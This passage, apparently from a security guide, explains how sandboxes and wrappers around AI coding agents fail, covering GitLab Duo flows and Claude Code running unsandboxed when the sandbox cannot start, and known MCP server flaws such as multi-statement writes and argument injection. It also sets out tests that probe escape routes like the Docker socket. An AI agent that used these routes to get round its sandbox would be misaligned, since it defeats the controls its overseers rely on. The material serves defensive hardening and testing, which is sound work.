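GitLab Duo, GitLab's set of AI agents, can carry out tasks called flows on a runner, a machine for automated jobs. A sandbox limits which files and internet addresses a flow can reach. If the sandbox program is missing, or the machine prevents it from isolating the flow, the flow runs anyway by default. GitLab says the job's log then contains a warning and administrators' network rules no longer apply. The flow can contact any address that the runner can.

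This keeps flows working on machines that can't support the sandbox. But a warning in an automated job's log only helps if someone reads it, and the flow may have finished by then. An administrator who has listed permitted addresses could easily believe the list is in force when it isn't.

GitLab later added a setting called "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable". When it's on, the job fails if the sandbox can't start, and individual projects can't turn the requirement off in their configuration file. A user whose flow didn't run will probably ask why, so the problem is also more likely to be noticed.

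GitLab points out that the setting looks for a program with the sandbox's name, but a project that supplies its own container image or setup script decides which program has that name. GitLab therefore can't guarantee isolation in such projects. For jobs that may run without the sandbox, it recommends a firewall on the runner's host or an equivalent rule in Kubernetes. The firewall is outside the job and works whether or not the sandbox starts, so it would also help in projects with their own images.

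Claude Code also defaults to showing a warning and running commands without a sandbox if its sandbox can't start, though Anthropic offers a setting that makes this an error. By design, when a command fails because of the sandbox, the model may retry it outside with the user's approval. Another setting disables these retries.

A wrapper should refuse a request whenever something goes wrong, including when its allowlist is missing, it can't parse the request, or it can't use its own records. For example, if it can't open the file in which it counts the hour's e-mails, it should refuse to send another. It can also refuse operations that change something when it can't write to its log. These refusals will sometimes stop legitimate work, and the owner has to accept this or provide a second copy of the wrapper.

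### Tests that expect a refusal

Anthropic advises users of Claude Code's sandbox to check that their settings don't block legitimate work. This check is worth doing, but it can't reveal a restriction that doesn't work. The PostgreSQL server would have passed it. The server would even have passed a simple security test, because it refused a statement to delete tables when that statement was sent on its own.

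A useful test begins with what the wrapper promises and then questions each assumption behind the promise:

| Promise | Test that the faulty version passes | Test that reveals the fault |
|---|---|---|
| The database server only reads | Send one statement that writes; expect a refusal | Send several statements in one request; expect a refusal |
| The Git server uses one repository | Ask for the history of that repository | Ask for the history of a second repository; expect a refusal |
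| The diff tool only displays changes | Compare two branches | Send a value that begins with a dash; expect a refusal |
| Flows run in a sandbox | Run a flow on a working machine | Make the sandbox unavailable; expect the job to fail |

Many of these tests are short. The function `build_comment`, which builds the command for commenting on a GitHub issue, accepts only an issue number from the agent. This code checks that it refuses several other values:

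```python
@pytest.mark.parametrize("number", ["", "twelve", "-12", "12 13", "1234567890"])
def test_refuses_other_values(number):
    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
        build_comment(["issue", "comment", number])

def test_refuses_extra_words():
    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
        build_comment(["issue", "comment", "12", "extra"])
```

Such tests examine one function and can't show that the whole system works. The developer should also send requests from inside the sandbox, through the same connection the agent uses, and then check the result on the other side. A program may change a file and then report an error, so a test of a read-only database should check that the rows are still there, even if the request returned an error. These tests need a disposable database or repository because a test that finds a flaw may also do damage.

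Other routes also need tests. A script inside the sandbox can try to read the wrapper's settings, open Docker's socket and connect to GitHub without the wrapper, and all three attempts should fail. If the script runs at the start of every session, it can also catch a sandbox that has failed open. The developer puts a harmless marker file where the sandbox should hide it, and the agent doesn't start if the script can read the file.

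No set of tests covers every possible request, and developers tend to test for mistakes they already have in mind. The tests are most useful after a change. If someone rewrites `build_comment` to accept a new option, rerunning the tests will show whether the wrapper still refuses the bad requests they cover.

### Fixes that don't reach users

The PostgreSQL server had the flaw from its first release in November 2024, and a researcher reported it eight days later. Datadog independently reported it in April 2025 and supplied a fix. Anthropic fixed the flaw on 29 May, six months after the first report, and archived the server the same day because it wasn't ready for production use.

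It never published the corrected version where people download the server, so someone who installed the latest version from npm, a public collection of JavaScript packages, still got the flaw. In August 2025, according to Datadog Security Labs, the vulnerable version 0.6.2 still had about 21,000 downloads a week from npm, and the Docker image had about 1,000. Automated systems cause many of these downloads, so the number of people at risk is unknown. Zed had released a corrected copy in April, on the day it received Datadog's fix.

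The Git server's flaws took nearly as long to fix. Cyata sent its first report on 24 June 2025, and a day later Anthropic classified it as informative, meaning it didn't require a fix. A second report in July described the argument injection and a way to run code. Anthropic accepted the report in September and fixed the remaining flaws in December. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s official Git MCP server hit by chained flaws* (2026) reports that Cyata published its account on 20 January 2026. Users therefore had about a month to update before the details were public.

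Even then, *How to Actually Patch CVE-2025-68145, CVE-2025-68144, and CVE-2025-68143 in mcp-server-git*, by the security vendor Geordie AI, reported that the official Docker image still contained version 0.6.2, which predates the repairs. An owner therefore has to check which version is running, not just the date of the last update.

Severity ratings are a poor guide to which updates can wait. GitLab's database lists the argument injection at 7.1 out of 10 ("high"), while OSV lists it at 6.3 ("medium") under a newer version of the same scoring system. A company that promptly fixes only "high" flaws would not promptly fix this one if it relied on OSV. Neither score accounts for what the owner's own server can reach, which matters more for a wrapper.

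If there is no fix, the owner can stop using the wrapper or reduce its access. If the maintainer has archived the project, the owner should plan to replace the wrapper, because nobody is likely to fix the next flaw either.
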